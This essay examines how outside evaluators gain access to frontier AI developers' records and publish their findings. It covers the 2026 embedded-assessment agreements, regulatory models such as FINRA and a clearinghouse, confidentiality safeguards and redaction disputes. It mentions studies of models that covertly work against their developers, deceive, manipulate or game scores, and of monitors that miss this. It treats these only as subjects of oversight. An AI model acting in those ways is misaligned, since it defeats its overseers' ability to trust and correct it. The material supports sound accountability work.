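Courts enforce contracts, but they usually do so by awarding money for a loss, and an unpaid evaluator that never receives the promised transcripts has lost very little money. To get the transcripts, it would have to seek a court order against a company it hopes to review again. The public has the most at stake in the review, but it isn't a party to the contract and normally can't sue.

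A company can easily make a public commitment and almost as easily abandon it. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken promise as deception, but it would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and few people choose a chatbot based on its evaluators' access rights. To make its promise more credible, a company can write it into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, and would then risk a fine for breaking it. The company could still amend the framework, but it would have to publish the change and give a reason.

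### From the September pledges to the November agreements

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar pledge the same day. Apollo Research understood the companies' commitments to cover training, evaluation and deployment. The AI Evaluator Forum letter, published six days later, also cites posts by Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft supporting embedded outside evaluators.

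Later documents were more detailed but promised less. On 22 September, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle is that the company should have time to fix what assessors find before they publish it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

A week later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement at the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, give its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and describe its commitments as voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a four-point plan. Companies are to adopt internal controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, and to give the staff who oversee those controls enough power. An independent board committee is to review internal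 progress reports on the controls. The points on outside assessment set broad requirements.

President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. It gives a reviewer little help in a dispute, because a developer could satisfy broad requirements for outside assessment without showing anyone a transcript. The committee might be more useful, since it lets evaluators complain to someone other than the company's management.

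On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit lab that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He thinks OpenAI is probably retreating from that pledge to the weaker Accord commitments, but hopes he is wrong.

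Anthropic has an arrangement with Faculty, a British AI company that is part of the consultancy Accenture. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture also announced a multi-year business partnership to bring Claude to large organisations and train about 30,000 Accenture staff in using it. Faculty may be capable of a tough review, but its parent company would have a lot to lose if that review reached an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic should explain how it keeps the two relationships separate.

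METR also reviewed Anthropic, publishing an assessment in November of how much AI speeds up the company's own research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the concern that followed over how close the leading companies are to having AI build its successors autonomously.

### What OpenAI's four agreements provide

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for all four assessors on matters such as the secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, though the assessments differ considerably.

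| Assessor | Question | Records and access | Time and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | At first, selected models, checkpoints, training data and test results; records of interventions in training; monitoring systems and what they flagged | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in ways its tests and monitors missed? | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A first phase on this run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement |
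| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score)? | Selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, safety case documents, and raw reasoning from a handful of models | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

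This gives METR clearly better access to records than it had in the gpt-oss review, when OpenAI sent it transcripts from a practice model. METR can now set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to do, but only within a run that OpenAI chose. Any fault rate that METR estimates will therefore apply only to that run.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Disagreements go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the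 OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly and will give it the full, unredacted findings.

The contract leaves the decision to OpenAI, so a refusal wouldn't normally breach it. Transluce has the right to complain and to tell the public. Those rights could be quite effective against a company that wants a credible review, but they would have little effect on one willing to accept the embarrassment.

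Like METR, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. Refusing payment removes one reason for reviewers to be lenient, but someone else has to pay their staff. Apollo's team alone will spend two person-years on one company and one kind of risk. Donors can probably fund a few such pilots, but they seem unlikely to fund permanent inspection of every frontier developer.

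Unlike the other agreements, Goodfire's produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't count as a fourth independent review because Goodfire is debugging a model for its developer, not checking the developer's claims.

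The agreements also cover a narrow range of subjects. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. This is a sensible place to start because outsiders most need the company's records in these areas. But nobody in this group will check whether OpenAI's biology tests were sound or whether its filters stop people from using GPT-6 Astra to hack into systems.

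### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter sets out five minimum conditions for a credible embedded evaluation. OpenAI's programme meets some of them:

| Condition | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and keep editorial control | Partly met | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, subject to redactions. Goodfire's independence is doubtful |
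| Several organisations with different expertise cover the priority risks | Partly met | Four organisations take part, but all work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
| Evaluators can be open about methods, terms and findings, and can reach the board | Partly met | Transluce can disclose its terms and go to the board committee, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Unknown | Transluce's published terms include a way to escalate disputes but no such protection |
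| Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees | Unmet | Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's |

The third condition allows redaction only for critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only through a time-limited process. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns.

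Protection from retaliation is easy to overlook while the developer and evaluator are on good terms. The letter asks for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. An evaluator without either may soften its findings without being asked. A developer could address much of this in one paragraph of the contract, by promising not to sue over good-faith findings and by paying the evaluator's costs into an account the developer can't freeze.

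Many signatories have an interest in the outcome because they run or work for organisations that hope to do this work. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity in September, and two months later Transluce accepted less access than the letter's minimum. The two decisions may be consistent, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment, with deeper access, in early 2027, and an evaluator that insists on full access may not get any. But each agreement on weaker terms makes it easier for the next developer to offer the same.

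The Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard that defines terms for outside evaluations. METR's early 2026 report on four companies was one of the standard's first uses. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare Anthropic's terms with OpenAI's line by line, which is difficult to do from the companies' own announcements.

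### Why the companies started with less

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that matter most for the safety claims under review.

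Companies have reasonable grounds for limiting what outside reviewers can see. A frontier developer's training code and model weights are among the most valuable trade secrets in the world, and an outsider with an employee's laptop is one more person a foreign government could try to recruit. Even among employees, few can see everything. Some companies will also want to see how a reviewer handles less sensitive information before sharing more. Reviewers who are checking specific claims also don't need all of the company's files.

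These arguments support limiting what reviewers can copy or take away more than they support limiting what reviewers can learn. NPR reports that Apollo's evaluators must bring in OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

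An employee who is worried about a test is therefore supposed to tell an outsider while the company listens, which will deter anyone who is afraid of a manager. Access to Slack is harder to grant because the messages contain personal gossip and plans for unrelated products. OpenAI could limit a search to the channels where staff discussed the tests under review, which would probably contain most of what a reviewer needs.

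By early December the first dispute had become public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued.

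OpenAI and Apollo may be describing the same offer. OpenAI's announcement promised Apollo "selected" models, checkpoints and data for a first stage, so OpenAI can say that a small selection is only the beginning. But Apollo has only four months to examine the four claims it agreed to assess, including one that models never attempted subversion during internal use. One part of one model's training provides no evidence about that claim. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports the group's view that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

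The dispute also gives an idea of how such agreements work in practice. As far as outsiders can tell, Apollo's most effective way to enforce its terms was to post on social media. This worked to the extent that reporters put the question to OpenAI's executives, but it probably used up some goodwill, and Apollo can't do it often. The parties would have had less to argue about if they had attached a list of records and delivery dates to each claim.

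OpenAI also has a reason to settle. According to Faisal, the company argues that the US government currently lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations such as Apollo. An inconclusive report from Apollo would weaken that argument more than an unfavourable report would, because an unfavourable report would at least show that outside reviewers can find problems.

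### An industry body that could compel records

If an industry body set access rules for all its members, evaluators would not each have to negotiate alone. In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that the essay prompted talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the talks had begun before Amodei's call in September. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea.

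FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation funded mostly by its members' fees. Under Rule 8210, its staff can require member firms and the people who work for them to hand over information and testify under oath, and can inspect and copy a firm's books and records. Staff can use these powers in routine examinations as well as investigations, without going to court. FINRA can suspend a firm that doesn't comply, and an individual who ignores a request entirely can expect a ban from the industry.

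An equivalent rule for AI would give reviewers nearly all the access they lack under OpenAI's agreements. The body's staff could ask for the index of every run of a virology test, choose which transcripts to read and question the person who set the threshold. OpenAI couldn't refuse on the grounds that the scope of the assessment was still under discussion.

But the rule depends on federal law. Most brokers that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, so a firm can't stay in business without its membership. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm through its fast-track procedure before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

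An AI company that lost its membership of a voluntary body could still release models. Meta might never join, and a developer in China would have no reason to. The companies with the worst records would be the most likely to stay out, and members would pay for inspections that their rivals avoided.

The members could try to make membership matter by refusing to deal with outsiders, but competitors who do this together risk breaking antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had told its members to cut their telephone and wire links to two outside brokers and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court held that securities regulation didn't protect the exchange from an antitrust claim when it had given the brokers no notice or hearing. An AI standards body would want an explicit exemption from Congress, and fair procedures whether or not it got one.

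Contracts and industry rules could also put pressure on AI developers to give reviewers access. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experts to inspect its members' plants. The institute has no legal power over its members, but the industry's mutual insurer requires membership and takes the institute's ratings into account. Insurers or cloud providers could set similar conditions for AI developers. The nuclear operators also knew that a federal regulator could shut them down and that an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Since the Hugging Face incident, AI companies may worry that an incident at one company would hurt the others, but they feel little threat of a regulator shutting them down.

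### How accounting inspectors read the auditors' files

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects auditors rather than the companies they audit. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its inspectors choose audits and read the working papers, which record the auditor's evidence and reasoning. They visit the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Auditors must keep their working papers for seven years.

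The board can also revoke the registration of a firm that refuses to cooperate, and an unregistered firm may not audit a company listed in the United States. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget. Most of the board's funding comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so an audit firm can't reduce it by refusing to cooperate.

Even this power failed when another government blocked inspections. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities prevented the board from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress threatened to end American trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the board couldn't inspect, and in 2022 the inspectors gained access. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits. The board said this was consistent with first inspections in other countries, which suggests that serious deficiencies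 may be common in audits that nobody inspects.

In AI, the equivalent of the audit firm is an evaluator such as Apollo or METR. Inspecting the evaluators' files would show whether they had read enough transcripts to support their conclusions, and would expose an evaluator that was too lenient with a client. But the inspectors could only check evidence the evaluator had kept. If developers insist that all records stay on their own machines, as they may for good security reasons, the evaluator's file may contain little more than notes. The inspectors would then need a right to examine the records held by the developer.

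An AI industry body would therefore have to decide whom it can compel. One modelled on FINRA would inspect the developers, while one modelled on the accounting board would inspect their reviewers. Developers will probably accept the accounting board model more readily, but it would achieve little until the reviewers have adequate access.

### A clearinghouse to choose the reviewers

In all these arrangements except the FINRA model, the developer can usually choose its reviewer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes removing that choice through a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system, which is partly intended to support new audit firms.

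There is good evidence that this kind of reform can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution.

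The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. It is also easier to repeat a pollution measurement than a judgement about whether a model could replace a leading virologist. An AI clearinghouse should therefore send a second team to repeat part of some reviews. This would be expensive, but it would give auditors a reason to be careful.

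Assignment also has drawbacks. Apollo has worked with OpenAI for some time, including on its training against scheming, and an auditor assigned at random might spend its first month learning what Apollo already knows. Few teams are qualified, so the clearinghouse might have only two or three to choose from, and some would have conflicts of interest. It could begin by letting a developer reject one candidate for a stated reason, and by keeping each auditor in place for a few years before rotating it.

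The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the proposal. A developer that dislikes its assigned auditor could leave the scheme and hire a friendlier one. Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, because the banks that issued them had been choosing and paying the agencies. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea and consider such a system, and the SEC never created one.

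Making auditors independent of developers may also make them dependent on the government. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, and that private auditors with government oversight could partly make up for this. But an administration that can pressure an agency can presumably also pressure a clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and decide whom each one audits. Courts might not uphold fixed terms for its directors. Published assignment rules, or a lottery among the qualified firms, would be harder to manipulate.

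Neutral assignment would not give an auditor any records. An auditor that the clearinghouse sent to OpenAI would still need a contract, and might have to argue over the word "selected". The FRONTIER Act would entitle auditors to all the records they reasonably need, but it would let each developer hire its own auditor. If Congress takes up the bill again, its sponsors could keep the clause on records and have a clearinghouse appoint the auditors, with a mandatory fee for developers.

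## Protecting confidential material and publishing findings

Developers have five main objections to opening their records. Reviewers could expose trade secrets, take them to a rival, lose them to hackers, read users' private conversations or spread dangerous technical details. A developer can use safeguards to make most of these harms unlikely, but the safeguards slow a review down, and some let the developer influence what the public learns from it.

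### The threats in the RUSI report

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts, including people from evaluators and frontier developers, for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They sorted the security risks of outside evaluation into seven categories and rated the severity of each for six types of access, from making ordinary queries to accessing the model's internals and computing infrastructure. They also proposed technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assigned responsibility for each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

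Google supported the project, and the report doesn't cover access by regulators. The ratings are "indicative" and reflect workshop discussions, so they are more useful for choosing safeguards than for proving that a request is too dangerous.

Several of the seven categories mainly concern access to the model. The table below applies all seven to a reviewer who only reads test records and lists one possible control for each.

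| Threat | How it could arise from reading test records | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Unlikely, unless the reading machine can also reach the model's weights | Keep the records on a separate system |
| Capability reconstruction | A rival trains its own model on thousands of leaked transcripts | Block bulk downloads |
| Model manipulation | Unlikely, because old records give no control over the model | Read-only access |
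| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Red-team records show which prompts defeated the safeguards | Limit successful attacks to named readers |
| Accidental exposure | A reviewer mentions an unreleased model in a café | Codenames and training |
| Credential compromise | An attacker steals a reviewer's login | Physical security keys |
| Access persistence | A reviewer's account still works after the review | A fixed end date, which someone checks |

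A developer that cites model theft as a reason to withhold transcripts is therefore citing a risk that comes from a different kind of access. It has a better case for restricting bulk copies.

### Trade secrets

The records behind a safety judgement often show how a company builds its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites computing and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish. A rival that learned which training change had made a model more capable could copy that change and skip the failed experiments.

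The usual safeguard is to have reviewers read confidential material on site without taking copies, which makes it harder to compare one company's logs with another's or to recheck a disputed figure. An agreement can reduce these difficulties by letting the reviewer return to the same records for a fixed period after publication.

On-site reading doesn't solve the problem when the confidential information is itself the evidence. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a Reuters account carried by BNN Bloomberg, cites a person who knew about past reviews as saying that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, a reviewer of automated AI research has to know how much a company's models speed up its own work, which its competitors would also like to know.

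### Leaks to rivals

The same account says that Anthropic and OpenAI worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to competitors. The companies and evaluators have discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

Observers could do a lot of damage to a review because they inhibit staff and will learn which claims the reviewer doubts. Evaluators have secrets too, such as test questions that a developer could use in training. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in outside evaluation, describes a "mutual privacy problem" in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. An automatic log of the files a reviewer opens would deter leaks less intrusively than observers, as long as the developer's security staff keep it from the team under review.

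A ban on working at two companies at once makes sense for individuals but not for organisations. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the ban applied to all of METR, one of the two companies would have to find another reviewer, and there are few to choose from. Using a separate team for each company would protect the companies nearly as well.

Readers may worry instead that an evaluator wants a job at the company under review. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, because its employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. These loopholes are worth closing, but they don't show that anyone has used them, so Bak-Coleman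 goes too far in describing the resulting evaluations as clearly captured. A waiting period could cover jobs at the reviewed company as well as at its rivals, and evaluators could be required to report any offer they receive during the review. Somebody would have to pay evaluators during the waiting period, or good candidates would go elsewhere.

Donations can create similar conflicts. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether a reviewer that received so much money from a rival's staff would treat it fairly. Disclosure lets OpenAI and readers take the conflict into account, though it doesn't remove it.

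### Security breaches

Any reviewer who stores a developer's records gives hackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for running public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

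METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", for each unreleased model. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its transcripts. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Outside experts advise METR on security, and it tests or audits its systems at least once a year.

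These precautions make mistakes harder to catch, because colleagues outside the project can't read the transcripts. METR also tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, and generally to avoid sweeping statements about them. As a result, some of the people who know most about these companies can say less about them in public than an ordinary critic can.

If the records stay on the developer's systems, a break-in at the evaluator yields much less.

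### Personal data and hazardous details

Logs of everyday use contain information about real customers, which transcripts of a developer's tests rarely do. A reviewer may need those logs to check how often safeguards fail in practice. The developer can remove names before sharing the logs, but this doesn't always prevent identification. In 2006 AOL released the searches of about 650,000 people with numbers in place of names, and *New York Times* reporters identified one woman from her searches.

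Confidential material is safer if the reviewer writes a search, runs it on the developer's system and receives only counts and a few cleaned excerpts. But cleaning may remove context, such as whether a student or a laboratory worker asked a question about a pathogen, which can affect whether the question is alarming. For uplift studies, an easier solution is to ask participants beforehand to let outside reviewers read their chat logs.

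Hazardous details need stricter controls. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a virus more dangerous could help an attacker, so only a few vetted specialists should read the full version, on secure premises. Other reviewers can work with copies in which the crucial steps are blacked out. But those steps usually determine whether the model's answer was right, so these reviewers must rely on the specialists' judgment. At least two specialists should read each disputed transcript independently, which is difficult because few people are qualified.

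A reviewer can agree to publish details of a software flaw after a set delay, because the details become much less dangerous once most users have installed a fix. Instructions for making a pathogen have no date after which they can be published.

### How a controlled review works

Suppose a reviewer wants to read the records of a virology test. The safeguards could work together as follows:

1. The developer vets the reviewer within a fixed number of days and gives a reason if it rejects anyone. Without that duty, it could exclude its toughest critics on vague security grounds.
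2. The reviewer works in a secure room on the developer's computer, which can search the records but can't reach the model's weights or copy files to another device.
3. The system logs each file the reviewer opens. Security staff may consult the log to investigate a leak, but the team that ran the test may not see it.
4. A security officer checks any notes the reviewer wants to take away, and removes only details on an agreed list. The full notes stay in a sealed folder in case of a dispute.
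5. The developer logs every record it withholds, with its place in the index, the reason, the person who decided and the substitute offered. The reviewer keeps a copy of this log.
6. The developer closes the reviewer's accounts on an agreed date, and both sides confirm it in writing.

The log of withheld records can help a reviewer decide whether to challenge a withholding decision before reading any of the records. If a developer withholds 30 of 250 transcripts, and the index shows that the model succeeded in 27 of those 30, the reviewer has good reason to challenge the decision.

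### The right to see and the right to publish

A right to see a record doesn't include a right to publish what it shows. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or responsibility to disclose its findings, and didn't consider the work an audit. Someone who heard only that METR had tested GPT-4 could easily have assumed that METR would warn the public about any problem it found.

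In September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But on 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on.

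Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its work with reviewers. It said reviewers it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept a right to review and approve reports while the firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and reviewers could say when it had made large cuts.

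The report rests on anonymous sources and describes negotiations, so the companies' early demands may be weak evidence of the final terms. Two days later, Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work inside the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the company can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

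An inexperienced reviewer may well misread a log, but the developer could correct the mistake in written comments without having a right to sign off the report. New firms also have the least bargaining power to resist pressure. As for OpenAI's policy, a small cut can matter more than a large one. For example, removing the sentence that gives the highest test score may leave readers unable to tell whether the model crossed a threshold. Reviewers should be able to report any cut that affects the support for their findings, regardless of its length.

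### Who decides what to remove

A contract or statute can settle disputes over publication in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer approval | The developer, for the whole report | Strongest protection for secrets | The developer can block an unwelcome finding |
| Removal of named secrets | The developer, within listed categories | The conclusion normally survives | Broad categories can cover most of the evidence |
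| Neutral referee | Someone independent of both sides | Neither side judges its own case | Slower, and one more person sees the secrets |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Officials, who receive the full text | The government can act on all the evidence | The public may learn nothing |

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one part of the company's August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its comments without altering their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but the public would have had no such statement to read if Anthropic had vetoed it. A developer that wants a right of approval should at least have to announce each review when it starts, so that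 the public will notice if no report appears.

Redacting named secrets works best when the list of secrets is short. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter doesn't include embarrassment among its grounds for redaction, but it does include intellectual property, which is broad enough that developers could misuse it. The developer should have to label each redaction with the ground for it and explain privately to the reviewer why that ground applies.

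There is some evidence that developers can redact reports fairly. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to its pilot sabotage report were justified on balance and that the public version indicated them accurately. For the Claude Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) examined five redactions. Four were labeled as intellectual property, which METR thought appropriate, although one of those passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. The fifth was labeled "public safety", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security". These complaints are small, but Anthropic was editing its own reports in both cases, and a company may be more tempted to cut a critical passage that someone else wrote.

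A retired judge with a technical adviser could serve as referee, reading the disputed passage and both sides' arguments in private. Judges often examine trade secrets this way. To limit delay, the referee could rule within ten business days and release the undisputed parts of the report in the meantime.

A confidential report is useful only if the regulator is competent and willing to act. PBS News described informal reporting to the White House at the federal testing center, which could also make the public reluctant to trust a reassuring verdict. The best approach is probably to publish a version from which the developer can remove secrets it names, send disputes over those removals to a referee, and give the regulator the full report.

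### Meta-transparency

When reviewers can't publish the evidence, they can still disclose the terms and limits of their review. This disclosure, sometimes called "meta-transparency", covers who chose and paid the reviewers, which records they requested but didn't get, how long they had, and whether the developer could change the report. Readers also need to know whether the conclusions depend on anything the developer removed.

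METR held much of this right in its November work at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR reports that it freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

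Despite the redactions, METR published a finding that Anthropic would probably have preferred to leave out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

But readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Another expert might have read it differently. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, it can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. This is a strong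 argument for publishing evidence on loss of control and automated research, but it is weaker in biology, where publication could do more harm and reviewers can draw on an older science.

Describing a redaction can itself reveal a secret. METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe for this reason, and it warns staff in its confidentiality policy that saying they don't have access to one model can reveal which models they do have. A developer should therefore be able to make a description vaguer, but not to remove the statement that it cut something or that a finding depends on the cut material.

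### Showing that nobody edited the conclusion

In the hypothetical virology case, suppose a reviewer has now read all 250 transcripts, including those from the exploratory session that the system card left out, and found that the model did pass the threshold in that session. The transcripts contain hazardous virology, and the tools used in the session are a trade secret, so the reviewer has agreed to publish only a conclusion. Readers will want to know whether the developer changed that conclusion.

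Before showing the developer a draft, the reviewer gives the complete report to the referee. The reviewer then adds a long random string to the conclusion and publishes a hash of the combined text, which is a short code computed from it. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly write another text that produces the same one. The random string stops people from working out the conclusion by hashing likely sentences and comparing the results.

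The developer then has ten business days to correct facts and request cuts. Afterwards the reviewer publishes the conclusion, the random string and a statement such as this:

> We read all 250 runs of the test, with their grading and the documents on the threshold. This evidence does not support the Developer's claim that the Model is below the threshold. The Developer could remove confidential details but could not change or block this conclusion. It removed all the scores and transcripts that our conclusion depends on, citing public safety and trade secrets. The wording of our conclusion is the same as in the version we sealed before the Developer saw a draft. The referee holds the full report.

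Anyone can now recalculate the hash and confirm that the conclusion hasn't changed. If the developer finds a real mistake and the reviewer revises the conclusion, the reviewer should publish both versions and explain the difference. The referee can confirm the explanation if the details are secret.

The hash can't be used to check whether the conclusion is correct or whether the reviewer was frank. To keep good relations with companies, METR sometimes omitted unflattering claims from its early 2026 report if they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. A second reviewer with the same access would be a better check on this kind of restraint than any hash.

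### The dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality rules also affect the employees who deal with reviewers. On 1 October 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for allegedly sharing the information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) reported that OpenAI said they had violated its protocols.

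The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in online posts. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak openly.

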